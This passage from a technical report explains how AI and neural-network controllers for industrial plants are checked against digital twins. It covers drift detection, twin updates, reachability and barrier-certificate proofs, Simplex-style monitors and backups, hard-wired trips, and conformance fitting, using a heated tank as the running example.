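A proof like this covers the description of the software, and engineers still have to show that the code matches that description. The main synchronisation rule is also weak for a safety case, because it only requires the twin's state to come close to the drone's eventually. The tank can heat from 60°C to 80°C in 400 seconds after a cooling failure, so its twin needs a deadline for synchronising.

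### Telling drift from noise

Even with a sound link, thermometer noise makes small shifts hard to see. An alarm on single readings has to ignore anything that noise could plausibly produce, so it misses a small error that persists. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds the evidence up over time:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + r_t − k)

Here r is the residual, the thermometer reading minus the twin's prediction, and k is an allowance subtracted at each step. Without drift, the residuals average zero, and subtracting k keeps bringing S back to zero. When the residuals average more than k, S climbs, and the test raises an alarm once S passes a threshold h.

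Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 K, with k = 0.5 K and h = 5 K. Fouling then lowers UA to about 4.76 kW/K, which warms the tank by 1 K. If the next six residuals are 1.6, 0.2, 1.9, 0.9, 1.4 and 2.2 K, S takes the values 1.1, 0.8, 2.2, 2.6, 3.5 and 5.2 K, and the alarm sounds at the sixth reading, although no single residual was large enough to be alarming.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. For independent, normally distributed noise, a standard approximation gives these averages:

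| Threshold h | Readings between false alarms | Readings needed to detect a 1 K shift |
|---|---|---|
| 4 K | About 340 | About 8 |
| 5 K | About 940 | About 10 |
| 8 K | About 19,000 | About 16 |

With one reading a minute, raising h from 5 K to 8 K lengthens the time between false alarms from 16 hours to 13 days and delays detection by only six more minutes. That is worthwhile if the drift is fouling, but probably not if the cooling has failed. A shift smaller than the allowance k does not make S grow steadily, so with k = 0.5 K the exchanger can foul to a UA of about 4.9 without reliably triggering an alarm.

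A CUSUM test that runs for long enough will certainly give a false alarm at some point. Zhang and colleagues wanted a limit on the chance of ever having one, because each alarm makes their software rebuild the twin's settings and restart the simulator. Their detector converts the mismatch between twin and network into a score z, measured in standard deviations from its normal level. For each of several possible shifts δ, it multiplies together a factor for every new score:

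exp(δz − δ²/2)

The detector takes a weighted average of these products, which starts at 1, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 1/α. If there is no drift and the noise fits the detector's assumptions, the chance of any false alarm before the next reset is at most α, however often the software checks. In simulations of 5,000 samples without drift, with α set to 5% and a check at every step, the detector gave a false alarm in 2.3% of runs, compared with 51.2% for an ordinary statistical test designed for a single check. The detector took an average of 68.9 samples to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, and 2.5 samples to detect a shift of three standard deviations.

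The logarithm of each product is a running sum of δ(z − δ/2). This is a CUSUM with an allowance of δ/2 but no floor at zero, so the sum falls far below zero during a long period without drift. Drift that starts afterwards has to bring the sum back up, which delays detection. Including small values of δ in the average reduces the problem. Still, Zhang and colleagues prove their bound on the delay for drift that begins at a reset, and they add an extra term for drift that begins later.

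They also ran the twin against real 5G software with a simulated radio channel, and changed the traffic partway through eight runs. The detector caught five of the changes one report after they began, along with an unplanned traffic failure. The other three changes raised no alarm. One happened while the twin was already resynchronising, and in the other two, the twin's continuous calibration absorbed the change before the mismatch grew large. This calibration is fine for accurate prediction but a problem for a proof, because the model changes without an alarm to record it.

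### How much does sensor drift matter?

Some drift changes the controller's decisions but has little effect on the plant. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, tested this on a synthetic twin, a simulated 20-zone building not modeled on a real one. A controller increased ventilation when its sensor read at least 1,000 ppm of carbon dioxide. Saad Saoud compared its decisions with those of an ideal controller that read the true concentration.

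At the normal drift setting, the two differed on 2.59% of decisions. At eight times that drift, they differed on 7.00%, but average air quality, energy use and comfort barely changed. At normal drift, smoothing the readings raised the share of differing decisions to 6.31%, because the smoothed signal reached the threshold late.

This is only weak reassurance for a safety case. The simulated drift went up and down without favoring either direction, so unnecessary ventilation roughly balanced missed ventilation. The errors from a thermometer that always reads 5 K low would not balance out, and Saad Saoud names lasting bias as the next thing to test. The outcome measures were also fairly insensitive to bad decisions. Even the ideal controller left the air above 1,000 ppm 41% of the time, against 48% with no control, so bad decisions could not worsen that measure much. Whether the tank breaks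 a limit like its 80°C one depends on the single worst moment, which averages don't show.

### Updating the twin and checking the update

A real alarm calls for an update, but an update can remove the residual and still leave the twin wrong. Suppose the tank is clean and its thermometer reads 5 K too low, showing 55°C. Recalibrating the twin to that reading gives UA = 100/15, or about 6.7 kW/K. This removes the residual, but the twin's value for the exchanger's conductance is then a third too high.

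Zhang and colleagues measured the same effect in simulated networks where they knew the true settings. Searching for better settings cut the twin's error from 18.9% to 10.3%, but it moved only about four of the eleven continuous settings closer to their true values and moved the rest further away. The researchers therefore don't treat a low residual as evidence that the settings are right.

In *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) add a test between retraining a twin and using it. They tried it on simulated metal 3D printing, in which a laser melts material onto a part and a neural network predicts the temperature and depth of the melted pool. Partway through the print, they gradually replaced 7.3% of the stainless steel with another steel.

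The detector tracks how much each new measurement would change the network's parameters. It raised an alarm 239 steps after the change began in one experiment and about 300 steps after in another. The software then collected 300 samples and retrained a copy of the network, adjusting under 1% as many parameters as the original contains. It compared the copy with the original on 50 new samples, and the copy replaced the original only if its errors were lower by a statistically significant amount. After three failures in a row, the system can stop and ask a person to intervene.

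With this procedure, the pool was too deep in 15.5% of the steps where the limit applied, compared with 46% with no updates and 18% with an update at every step. The controller was designed to respect the limit with at least 95% probability, so it still broke the limit about three times as often as intended. Part of the reason is that the old model stays in use while the procedure waits for data. The test also compares the new model only with the old one, so a model can pass and still be too inaccurate for the safety limit. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods they tried fully restored the intended performance.

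The detector also needs recalibrating after each update, which takes another 700 samples. How well the detector then works depends on how the network was retrained. On a simpler simulated system under noisy conditions, Chen and colleagues' preferred method led to false alarms in 3 of 30 runs and missed no drift. Retraining only the last layer led to false alarms in 23 of 30, and retraining the whole network led to missed drift in 9 of 30.

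In Liveline's factories, a retrained twin must accurately predict held-out production runs before the software trains a new controller on it. The new controller is then tested separately, with a conventional controller ready to take over. Gu and colleagues report that 78% of retrained models pass. That suggests about ten accepted updates per product each year, each of which counts as a new model for the purposes of a proof.

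### What an update does to a proof

A changed model needs a new proof unless the old proof already allowed for the change. A proof's disturbance set is the range of unmodelled influences and errors it allows for. The tank's basic proof allows any UA of at least 2.5 kW/K, so it still holds if UA is updated from 5 to 4, but not if it is updated to 2.4. At full power, a tank with a UA of 2.4 would settle at 81.7°C, so a new proof would need a controller that never commands more than 96 kW.

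Two proofs about the same plant can have different disturbance sets. The design that cuts the heater after 300 seconds works only if the tank starts at 65°C or below, which at full power requires a UA of at least 4. Updating UA to 3.9 would therefore invalidate the proof about cooling failure but not the basic proof.

Changes to the equation are different from changes to its parameters. Suppose engineers discover that a reaction in the liquid gives off up to 30 kW. A tank with a UA of 4 is still safe, because the exchanger removes 160 kW at 80°C and at most 130 kW comes in. But the old proof assumed no reaction, so it no longer shows that the tank is safe, and someone has to write a new one.

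The plant must also stay inside the disturbance set, and the twin's estimate can be misleading about whether it does. If the true UA is 2.4 and the thermometer reads 5 K low, the display shows 76.7°C when the tank is at 81.7°C. The twin would then estimate UA at 2.7, which is inside the set, even though the tank is already over its limit. The estimate therefore has to exceed 2.5 by more than the sensor error could account for. The set must also cover any drift too small to trigger the alarm, and any further drift between the alarm and the response.

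A proof that assumes a wide disturbance set stays valid through more updates to the twin, but fewer controllers can pass it. Nobody can redo a proof every second, so engineers whose twins recalibrate continuously would have little alternative but to fix a parameter range in advance, prove safety across the whole range, and make the software reject any update outside it.

Even that check is difficult with a neural-network twin. Retraining changes thousands of numbers, none of which corresponds to UA, so an engineer can't see whether the new network stays within the old limits. The engineer would have to bound its predictions under every condition the proof covers, but the 50 samples in Chen and colleagues' test come only from recent operation. In Liveline's system the controller often changes too, and the plant's disturbance set doesn't cover a new controller. The tank's basic proof would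 still hold after that change, but only because it applies to any controller whose heater cannot exceed 100 kW.

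## How can an AI controller be proved safe on a twin?

The tank's basic proof works for any controller because, at 80°C, the exchanger removes twice as much heat as the heater can supply. Few plants have such a large safety margin. With a 300 kW heater, the same tank would pass 80°C if the controller kept the heater at full power, so a proof would have to account for the controller. Engineers can either prove that the neural network itself always behaves safely, or leave the network unproved and prove that a simpler system around it will intervene in time.

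### Following every possible path

A reachable set contains all the states a plant can get into from given starting states, under every disturbance the proof allows for. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to compute one for a plant that moves in discrete steps. The verifier starts with a box of states, meaning a range for each variable. It bounds every command the neural network controller could give in that box and every state those commands could lead to. This gives a new box, and the verifier repeats the calculation from there. If no box contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for the steps the verifier has covered.

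Exact reachable sets are usually too hard to compute, so the verifier uses boxes that are deliberately larger. If a box touches the unsafe region, the check is inconclusive, because the exact set may not reach that region.

The tank shows how boxes can become uselessly large. Suppose a controller sets the heater once a minute. It chooses 100 kW at 58°C and 10 kW less for every degree above that. If C is 2,000 kJ/K and the heat flows stay constant within each minute, the temperature a minute later is

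T + 0.03(Q − 5(T − 40))

where 0.03 is 60/2,000. A tank that starts between 58 and 62°C will be between 58.3 and 60.5°C after a minute. A crude verifier would first work out that the power lies between 60 and 100 kW, then combine any power in that range with any temperature in the box. That includes 100 kW at 62°C, which the controller never chooses, and the result is a box from 57.1 to 61.7°C. The true range nearly halves every minute, but the calculated one grows by 15%. If the verifier also ignored the heater's 100 kW limit, its box would include 80°C after 17 minutes, although the controller actually settles at about 58.7°C.

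Better verifiers track how the command depends on the state. α,β-CROWN, the program that Li and colleagues describe, puts straight lines above and below each curved or kinked operation in the network. For example, a ReLU, a common network component, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the input x lies between −1 and 3, the output lies between zero and 0.75(x + 1). Chaining such lines together gives bounds on the command that still vary with temperature. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the program splits the box and tries again on each part, a method called branch and bound. A graphics processor can work on tens of thousands of these parts at once.

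*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that more precise methods scale poorly. It tries to ease the problem by combining this forward calculation with a backward one, which finds the earlier states that could lead to a target set of states.

### A boundary the plant cannot cross

Reachability analysis covers a fixed number of steps, but a plant may run for years. A barrier certificate can give a proof with no time limit. It is a function h of the plant's state that meets three conditions:

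1. Every state with h ≥ 0 satisfies the safety specification.
2. The plant starts in a state with h ≥ 0.
3. Wherever h ≥ 0, dh/dt ≥ −αh for some fixed α > 0.

The third condition limits how fast h can fall, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero. After time t, h is at least its starting value times e^(−αt), which is never negative. The plant therefore stays in states with h ≥ 0, all of which are safe. If the proof allows for disturbances, the third condition must hold under all of them.

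The basic proof for the tank can be rewritten in this form with h = 80 − T, the margin below the limit. With the original heater at full power and C at 2,000 kJ/K, dh/dt is 0.05 − 0.0025h, so the third condition holds with α = 0.0025 per second.

The certificate is more useful when the cooling can fail. With no heat leaving the tank, dh/dt is −Q/C, and the third condition becomes Q ≤ αC(80 − T). For the same α, the controller may request at most 5(80 − T) kW, which is 100 kW at 60°C, 50 kW at 70°C and 0 kW at 80°C. Any controller that keeps to this limit is safe with or without cooling, so the verifier only has to check whether the network's command ever exceeds it, without tracking the tank's temperature over time.

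Mitsch recommends this division of work in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* and calls the permitted commands a control envelope. A theorem prover shows that every controller inside the envelope is safe indefinitely, and a separate tool checks that the network stays inside it. According to Mitsch, including the whole network in the first proof typically makes that proof infeasible, but tools that check a network on its own can handle sizable ones.

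The tank's envelope holds despite large errors in C. Even if the controller updates only once a minute, the tank stays below 80°C as long as C is at least 300 kJ/K. But the envelope can fail if the thermometer reads 5 K low, because the controller could then request 25 kW when the tank is already at 80°C.

Finding h is the hard part. The obvious choice works for the tank, but for complicated plants engineers often train a second neural network to serve as the certificate and then verify both networks together. Li and colleagues recommend including the verifier's bounds in the training to make the networks easier to verify. For a simulated drone moving in two dimensions, a model trained this way took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

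### How large a system can verifiers handle?

Developers of these tools compare them in an annual friendly competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's round, in which four tools worked on 12 benchmarks. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) ran a new program, CLIPPER, on the 12 problems from the 2025 round. These problems have 2 to 12 state variables, and the largest controllers have about 500 neurons. The table gives a selection.

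| Problem | State variables | Neurons | Time span covered | CLIPPER's computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 100 | 5 s | 0.5 s |
| Turning a rigid body | 6 | 192 | 3 s | 3.5 s |
| Steering a simple vehicle | 4 | 500 | 10 s | 79 s |
| Avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 128 | 6 s | 865 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 220 | 2 s | 15 s (the specification is false) |
| Drone with four rotors | 12 | 192 | 5 s | No result |
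| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 s | No result |

CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 problems, and the best older tool solved eight. CLIPPER proved six controllers safe or successful. In the other four problems it solved, the specification was false, and solving the problem meant computing the reachable sets. Akinwande and colleagues call scalability "the central obstacle".

These results are further from an industrial twin than they appear in the table. They cover only seconds, and Mitsch says such guarantees last "at most seconds" in practice because the calculated sets are too large, which is of little use for a flight of several hours. Akinwande and colleagues also replaced each continuous plant with one that moves in discrete steps, so their proofs don't cover what happens between steps. They list a disturbance only for the simple vehicle, and it is a tiny one affecting its speed. A proof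 on a twin has to allow for much more, because a real exchanger's UA might be anywhere from 2.5 to 5 kW/K.

Using a smaller network as the controller might not make verification much easier, and simplifying the plant model would probably help more. CLIPPER can tighten its bounds by splitting either the plant's state or the behavior of a neuron. In the benchmarks it always split the state, because most of the looseness came from the plant's equations. At the start of the vehicle problem, only 7 of the 500 neurons could be either on or off within the box.

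Cameras make the problem much larger, because the verifier also needs a model of what the camera sees. Akinwande and colleagues studied an emergency braking problem in which a neural network generates the images. Earlier researchers had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, but a simple stopping-distance argument was enough for 1,105 of them, so analyzing the network added very little. The argument assumes that the controller never brakes and that only drag slows the car, so it covers any controller, as the tank's basic proof does.

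In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a network to generate the camera image for each state, then computed reachable sets for this learned world model combined with an image-based controller. They covered 20 steps of each of three standard toy problems, including balancing a pole on a cart. The calculations took 1.5 to 3.5 hours on 64 processor cores.

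For the pole, they verified 85% of the starting regions from which the controller succeeded in tests. When they widened the final sets to allow for the difference between the learned model's paths and the real ones, the figure fell to 13%. The "real" system was itself a simulation with rendered images. The drop was much smaller for the other two problems, from 96% to 94% and from 93% to 65%, so its size depends heavily on how quickly the plant amplifies small errors.

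### Leaving the AI unverified

Engineers can avoid analyzing the network if a simpler controller can take over from it. In the Simplex architecture, which dates from the late 1990s, the network runs the plant while a monitor tracks the plant's state. When the plant gets close to the edge of its safe region, the monitor switches control to a backup controller that engineers have verified. Engineers have to prove that the backup keeps the plant safe from any state in which it takes over, and that the monitor always switches in time. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so a company can retrain the network without redoing the proof.

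Suppose the tank's backup is a device that takes 60 seconds to cut the heat. In the worst case, the cooling has failed and the network holds the heater at 100 kW. The tank then warms by 100 × 60/C during the delay. That is 3 K if C is 2,000 kJ/K, so the monitor must act by 77°C. If C is 1,000 kJ/K, the tank warms by 6 K and the monitor must act by 74°C.

So this proof also needs a model, though a simpler one. It requires the heater's maximum power, the length of the delay and a lower bound on C. It doesn't need UA, because it assumes no cooling. But a year of steady readings can't determine C, and an engineer who used 2,000 kJ/K for a tank whose actual value is 1,000 kJ/K would set the monitor 3 K too high.

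Other errors lower the threshold further. A monitor that checks the temperature every ten seconds could act ten seconds late, so the threshold must drop by another 0.5 K if C is 2,000 kJ/K. If the thermometer might read 5 K low, the threshold must drop by 5 K more. The monitor would then have to act at a reading of 71.5°C, still well above the normal 60°C.

A slow backup can use up that room. With a delay of 300 seconds and a C of 1,000 kJ/K, the monitor would have to act before the tank passed 50°C. That is below the tank's normal temperature, so the network would never control it.

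The backup must also have a safe state to go to. For the tank, that state is "heater off". But if a reaction in the liquid gave off 30 kW, the tank would keep warming by 0.9 K a minute after the heater stopped, and the backup would need some way to restore cooling. Finding a safe state is even harder for a power grid, because disconnecting every customer is one of the outcomes its operators are trying to prevent.

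Even when the backup is safe, operators don't want it taking over constantly. Mitsch suggests also using the monitor during training. The monitor's formula can measure how close each command comes to causing trouble later, and including that number in the network's reward teaches the network to stay away from the threshold.

### Checking that the plant still follows the model

The tank's monitor checks for danger but doesn't test the model that produced its threshold. ModelPlex, a method Mitsch and André Platzer published in 2016, adds this test. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex turns the verified model into checks that run alongside the plant.

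The model is a loop in which a controller makes a decision, the physics runs for a while, and the controller decides again. The proof shows that the plant stays safe no matter how many times the loop repeats. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) describes how ModelPlex checks whether a single pass through the loop could have produced the change that the sensors just recorded. Software does the difficult logic in advance, reducing the check to a formula in the old and new readings that takes very little computing to evaluate. A further proof links this formula to the original model.

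Suppose a check of this kind uses a verified model of the tank with C = 2,000 kJ/K and a UA of at least 2.5 kW/K. At 60°C and full power, at least 50 kW leaves through the exchanger, so the tank can warm by at most 1.5 K in a minute. If the cooling fails completely, the tank warms by 3 K in that time. The check therefore detects the failure within a minute, at about 63°C, whereas the simple threshold wouldn't trigger until the tank reached 77°C, nearly five minutes later.

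Thermometer errors make the check less sensitive. If each reading can be off by 0.3 K, the check has to accept an apparent rise of about 2.1 K. A complete cooling failure would show a rise of at least 2.4 K, so the check would still catch it, but it could miss a partial failure. The 2018 paper extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors give only uncertain information about the state.

Such checks compare one step at a time, so they miss slow fouling, whose effect in any one minute is too small to raise an alarm. Finding it takes the cumulative tests used for drift. When a check does fail, the plant has done something the model doesn't allow, so a proof that the backup is safe may no longer apply if it relied on the same model. The tank avoids this problem when its cooling fails, because the backup's proof never assumed any cooling. Engineers designing a backup for another plant should try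 to make its proof rely on as few of the main model's assumptions as possible.

### Hard-wired trips

Many plants already have a version of this protection that uses no AI and often no software. A temperature switch on the tank could cut the heater's power through a relay at a fixed set point. This safety trip needs no live twin, no network connection and no up-to-date estimate of UA. It also keeps working if a bad software update affects the controller, the twin and the monitor together.

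This independence matters because an error in every copy of a program makes all the copies fail together. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for AI systems that help run equipment such as small nuclear reactors, cites a study of digital control systems prepared for the US nuclear regulator, which found that such errors were the main common-cause concern. The usual defenses are backups with a different design.

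But the trip's set point came from a model, even if nobody has run that model for years. If the relay and heater take 60 seconds to cut the heat, 77°C is the right set point only if C is 2,000 kJ/K. If the staff later start running the tank half full, C roughly halves, and the tank could reach 83°C even though the trip still operates at 77°C. Replacing the heater with a 150 kW one would let a full tank reach 81.5°C. A live twin could warn the staff about either change, while a trip can respond only once the temperature reaches its set point.

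A trip also has to use one set point for all conditions, which may force the plant to run further from its limit than necessary. It therefore makes sense to use both a trip and a software monitor. The monitor can intervene early and adjust to conditions, and the trip can protect the plant if the software is wrong, as long as someone recalculates the set point whenever the plant changes.

### Why the verifier seldom gets the full twin

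The tank's twin is one equation that anyone can read, whereas an industrial twin is often a simulation program that its users can run but not inspect. It may contain lookup tables for pumps and valves, rules that switch between operating modes, and solvers that repeat a calculation until the answer stops changing. Each run of the program gives the answer for only one input, so a million runs cover only a million cases.

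A verifier needs access to the operations inside the twin. Li and colleagues' method requires users to write the plant and controller as a graph of operations for which α,β-CROWN has bounds, such as addition, multiplication and sines. ModelPlex requires equations. A twin is a problem if nobody can open its code, or if the code has too many tables and switches to translate. A single lookup table isn't a serious obstacle, because a verifier could bound each of its cells.

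The number of variables is the other obstacle. Splitting each variable's range in half gives 4,096 boxes for a plant with 12 variables, and more than two quadrillion for the 51 quantities in the water-treatment twin mentioned earlier. Verifiers split the ranges more efficiently than this, but even 12 variables were too many for every tool that Akinwande and colleagues tried on the drone.

Engineers usually prove the controller safe on a simplified model with a few important variables. They then have to bound two differences, one between the plant and the twin and another between the twin and the simplified model. If the tank's temperature can differ by up to 2 K in the first case and 1 K in the second, the proof has to keep the simplified tank below 77°C to ensure that the real tank stays below 80°C.

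Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, fit a simple model to a physical plant or a detailed simulation, with enough uncertainty that the model's reachable set contains every measured output. They point out that a finite number of measurements can check this containment but not prove it in general.

Grosvenor and colleagues built a simplified model of a compact 100 kW reactor for its controller. Rotating drums control the reaction by turning either a reflecting or an absorbing side towards the core. The researchers used OpenMC, a detailed program that simulates the random paths of individual neutrons. They ran it hundreds of times at different drum angles and fitted smooth curves to the noisy results. The controller's model uses these curves in a few equations for the reactor's power and represents the heat with a single temperature.

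They tested OpenMC against measurements from a different reactor, a German-style pebble-bed design called HTR-10, and its prediction of how close the chain reaction comes to sustaining itself was off by only 0.0006. This is encouraging evidence for the neutron physics, but it does little to validate the step from OpenMC to the fitted curves or the use of a single temperature. Grosvenor and colleagues acknowledge that a production controller would need better heat modelling, estimates of uncertainty and validation against high-resolution simulations.

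### A physics gate for a microreactor

GURU also proposes how to keep an AI controller safe when the proof can't cover the AI itself. The planned reactor would run for long periods with no crew on site, while a person supervises from a distance. Grosvenor and colleagues divide the controller into three layers:

- A learned layer suggests and ranks movements of the control drums. It has no authority over safety.
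- A second layer compares the learned model's predictions with the live reactor. If the error exceeds a threshold, it rejects the suggestion.
- A physics model, simplified enough to run in time, makes the final decision. Engineers would certify in advance the conditions in which it is valid and how large its errors can be.

The last layer would apply the Simplex idea with a more elaborate monitor. Before any command reached the drums, this layer would simulate about 100 variations of it. If the reactor could exceed a hard limit, such as a maximum fuel temperature, the layer would block the command, no matter how highly the learned layer had ranked it. The reactor's conventional protection system would then take over, and the software would alert the supervisor.

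The safety case depends on this validated-physics gate, not on the learned model's average accuracy. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably calculate the probability of a systematic software fault, so good average accuracy is no basis for claiming safety. They want to report the learned model's performance separately from how well the complete system stays within its limits.

One of their own experiments supports the argument. They trained a controller for teams of simulated aircraft, treating collision avoidance as one goal to weigh against others, not as a hard limit. Between two versions, the team's success rate rose from 56% to 70% of scenarios, but the collision rate also rose, from 2.1% to 3.9%, so choosing by success rate alone would have favored the more dangerous version.

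The gate is still much weaker than a proof that covers every case. If 100 randomly chosen variations all stay within the limits, the true chance of a violation could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. The variations also share the same equations, so an effect missing from the model would be missing from all 100. The guarantee would have to come from the certified error bounds, and producing those bounds for a reactor's combined neutron, heat and material behavior takes most of the effort.

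That work has not yet been done. Grosvenor and colleagues have demonstrated a controller that scores its options with the simplified physics, but they describe the separate gate that would reject unsafe commands as a research target.

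## When does a proof on the twin hold for the plant?

A proof on a twin covers everything the twin can do, so it also covers the plant if the twin can do everything the plant can do. This relation is called conformance. Extra behaviours in the twin only make the proof harder to complete. It is worse if a plant behaviour is missing from the twin, because the verifier never checks it.

### Three kinds of conformance

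*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) defines three versions. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, with tank examples.

| Relation | What the twin must be able to produce | Claims that carry over | For the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Each of the plant's readings, taken separately, at its time step | What the outputs never reach | The temperature never exceeds 80°C |
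| Trace conformance | Each complete sequence of readings | Also the order and timing of outputs | Whenever the temperature passes 75°C, it is back below 70°C within ten minutes |
| Simulation conformance | Each sequence of internal states, together with its readings | Also claims about internal states | The steel wall never exceeds 90°C |

Suppose the twin treats the cooling water's temperature as an unknown constant between 39 and 41°C. At 100 kW, the twin's tank settles at a temperature between 59 and 61°C and stays there. In the plant, the water temperature varies between the same limits, so the tank temperature varies between 59 and 61°C too. The twin could have produced each of the plant's readings at that moment, so reachset conformance holds, and a proof on the twin that the tank never exceeds 80°C also holds for the plant. But the twin can't produce the plant's sequence of readings,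 because its tank temperature stays constant once settled. A proof on the twin that the settled temperature never changes by more than 0.5 K therefore doesn't hold for the plant.

For a limit like the tank's, reachset conformance is enough. Lützow and Althoff note that it is also necessary for transferring safety properties in general from the twin to the plant. If the plant could be at 70°C at some moment when the twin could not, then "the tank is not at 70°C at that moment" would be provable on the twin but false in the plant.

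Simulation conformance requires measuring internal states, which is often impossible in a plant. It is easier to establish against a detailed computer model, whose variables engineers can read directly. Engineers could therefore use simulation conformance between a detailed twin and the simplified model that the verifier analyses, and a weaker relation between the plant and the twin. Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, settled for reachset conformance when they modelled two robot arms striking a surface. They considered the stronger relations harder to achieve on robots with arbitrary disturbances and sensor noise.

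### Accuracy on average and error at worst

Calibration usually minimises an average error, and a twin can have a tiny average error without being conformant. Suppose 1,000 predictions of the tank's temperature are off by 0.1 K and one is off by 6 K. The average error is still about 0.1 K. But if the 6 K error is an underprediction that occurs when the twin is at its highest temperature, 76°C, the tank is at 82°C.

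Engineers can make such a twin conformant by adding a disturbance set, without improving its equations. The twin then predicts a range of temperatures wide enough to include the real one, and the verifier has to show that the whole range is safe.

Let e(k) be the largest possible difference between tank and twin after k steps, and let w be the largest new error that can enter in one step. Suppose that

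e(k+1) ≤ 0.9 e(k) + w

The factor 0.9 comes from the cooling. With C = 2,000 kJ/K and UA = 5 kW/K, the exchanger removes a tenth of any temperature difference every 40 seconds. If the twin starts at the tank's temperature, the errors can add up to at most

w (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10w

Suppose a proof on the twin, with no disturbance, shows a maximum temperature of 76°C. If w is 0.2 K, the real tank can be at most 2 K hotter, so it reaches at most 78°C and the proof still holds. If w is 0.5 K, the bound rises to 81°C and the proof fails, although the real tank may never get that hot. The proof holds for w up to 0.4 K.

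These errors are easier to judge as heat. Over 40 seconds, an error of 0.2 K corresponds to 10 kW of heat missing from the twin, and an error of 0.5 K to 25 kW. The proof therefore still holds if an unmodelled reaction gives off 10 kW, but not if it gives off 25 kW.

A larger disturbance set reduces performance. To tolerate a w of 0.5 K, the controller would have to keep the twin's tank below 75°C, and to tolerate 1 K, it would have to keep the tank below 70°C. In the 1 K case, an operator who wanted to run at 72°C would have to improve the twin or run without the proof.

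The factor must also include the controller's response, since the controller may set a different heater power when the tank is slightly hotter. If it lowers the power as the tank warms, errors fade faster. A badly trained network that raises the power could push the factor above 1. With a factor of 1.1, even a w of 0.2 K gives a useless bound of more than 140 K after half an hour.

### Fitting the disturbance set to data

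ConfID, a program by Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, finds w for twins with many sources of error. The engineer supplies the twin's equations and lists where errors could enter, such as the heater power, the cooling water and the thermometer. ConfID then calculates how wide the range for each error has to be.

For every recorded run, there must be errors within these ranges that would make the twin reproduce the measurements. ConfID finds the smallest ranges that satisfy this condition by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem:

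minimise γα, subject to d = Mβ and |β| ≤ α for every run

Here d lists the differences between the measurements and the twin's predictions, and β lists the errors that explain them. The matrix M gives the effect of each error on each later reading. The numbers in α are the widths of the ranges, and the weights γ reflect how much each width enlarges the twin's predictions.

All three kinds of conformance fit this form. Reachset conformance allows each reading to have its own explanation, even if the explanations contradict each other. Trace conformance requires a single list of errors to explain the whole run. Simulation conformance requires the errors in each step to turn one measured state into the next.

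The weights make the linear program attribute differences to the thermometer rather than to disturbances where possible. In the tank, 1 K of thermometer noise widens each prediction by 1 K, but a disturbance of 1 K in every step can build up to 10 K. Lützow and colleagues also state that, with noisy measurements, the guarantees apply to the measured values and not to the true ones. If the thermometer reads 5 K low, ConfID can produce a model that conforms perfectly to the readings while the tank is at 82°C and the display shows 77°C. Engineers therefore have to allow for sensor error separately.

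Nonlinear equations cause another difficulty, because M is only a linear approximation to the twin. ConfID widens the disturbance set to cover what the approximation misses. In tests on a simulated drone, the widening made the predicted sets 7–30% larger. Without it, the simulation-conformant model could reproduce only 70% of runs when the disturbances were largest.

The verifier deliberately enlarges the sets it computes, and engineers may have checked their measurements against these enlarged sets. A more precise verifier could then compute smaller sets that leave out some of the measurements. Lützow and Althoff therefore require the safety proof to use the same algorithm as the conformance check, or a more conservative one.

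### How well ConfID's models held up

Lützow and colleagues tested ConfID on a simulated pendulum 5% longer than its model, a simulated drone 5% heavier than its model, and recordings from a six-joint KUKA industrial robot. In each comparison, they fitted the ranges to 200 recorded runs and tested them on 100 new ones, then repeated this 50 times with different data.

The pendulum and drone models fitted for reachset conformance reproduced none of the new runs as complete sequences. Models fitted for trace conformance were almost no larger, yet they reproduced 97–98% of them. Fitting them was also faster, taking 1.4 seconds instead of 15 for pendulum runs of 50 steps. So an engineer who only needs to prove that a temperature never goes above 80°C would lose little by asking for trace conformance anyway. The engineer would lose more by asking for simulation conformance, which made the drone's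 predicted sets about 1.7 times as large.

For the KUKA robot, the trace-conformant models covered about 98% of the new runs. This is the most relevant result for a real plant, but each run was only five readings, a tenth of a second apart, and the new runs came from the same 34 recorded movements as the ones used for fitting. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the models would cover movements the robot had never made. The method also has a weakness near zero speed, where friction changes so steeply that the simulation-conformant models' allowance for approximation error grew without limit over several steps.

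A whole factory may be too large to test as one system. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) proves that reachset-conformant models remain conformant when connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. Engineers could therefore fit the tank's heater, exchanger and vessel separately. If each of four parts came in three variants, they would have 12 parts to test instead of 81 complete plants. When a part changes, they can widen its disturbance set at once and refit it after taking new measurements. A safety proof for the whole plant still holds after the change only if it already allowed for the wider set.

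The chances of error also add up across parts. If each of three models covers 99% of cases, the combination is guaranteed to cover only 97%. And a part may receive inputs in the plant that it never received on the test bench.

### How many runs does a small probability take?

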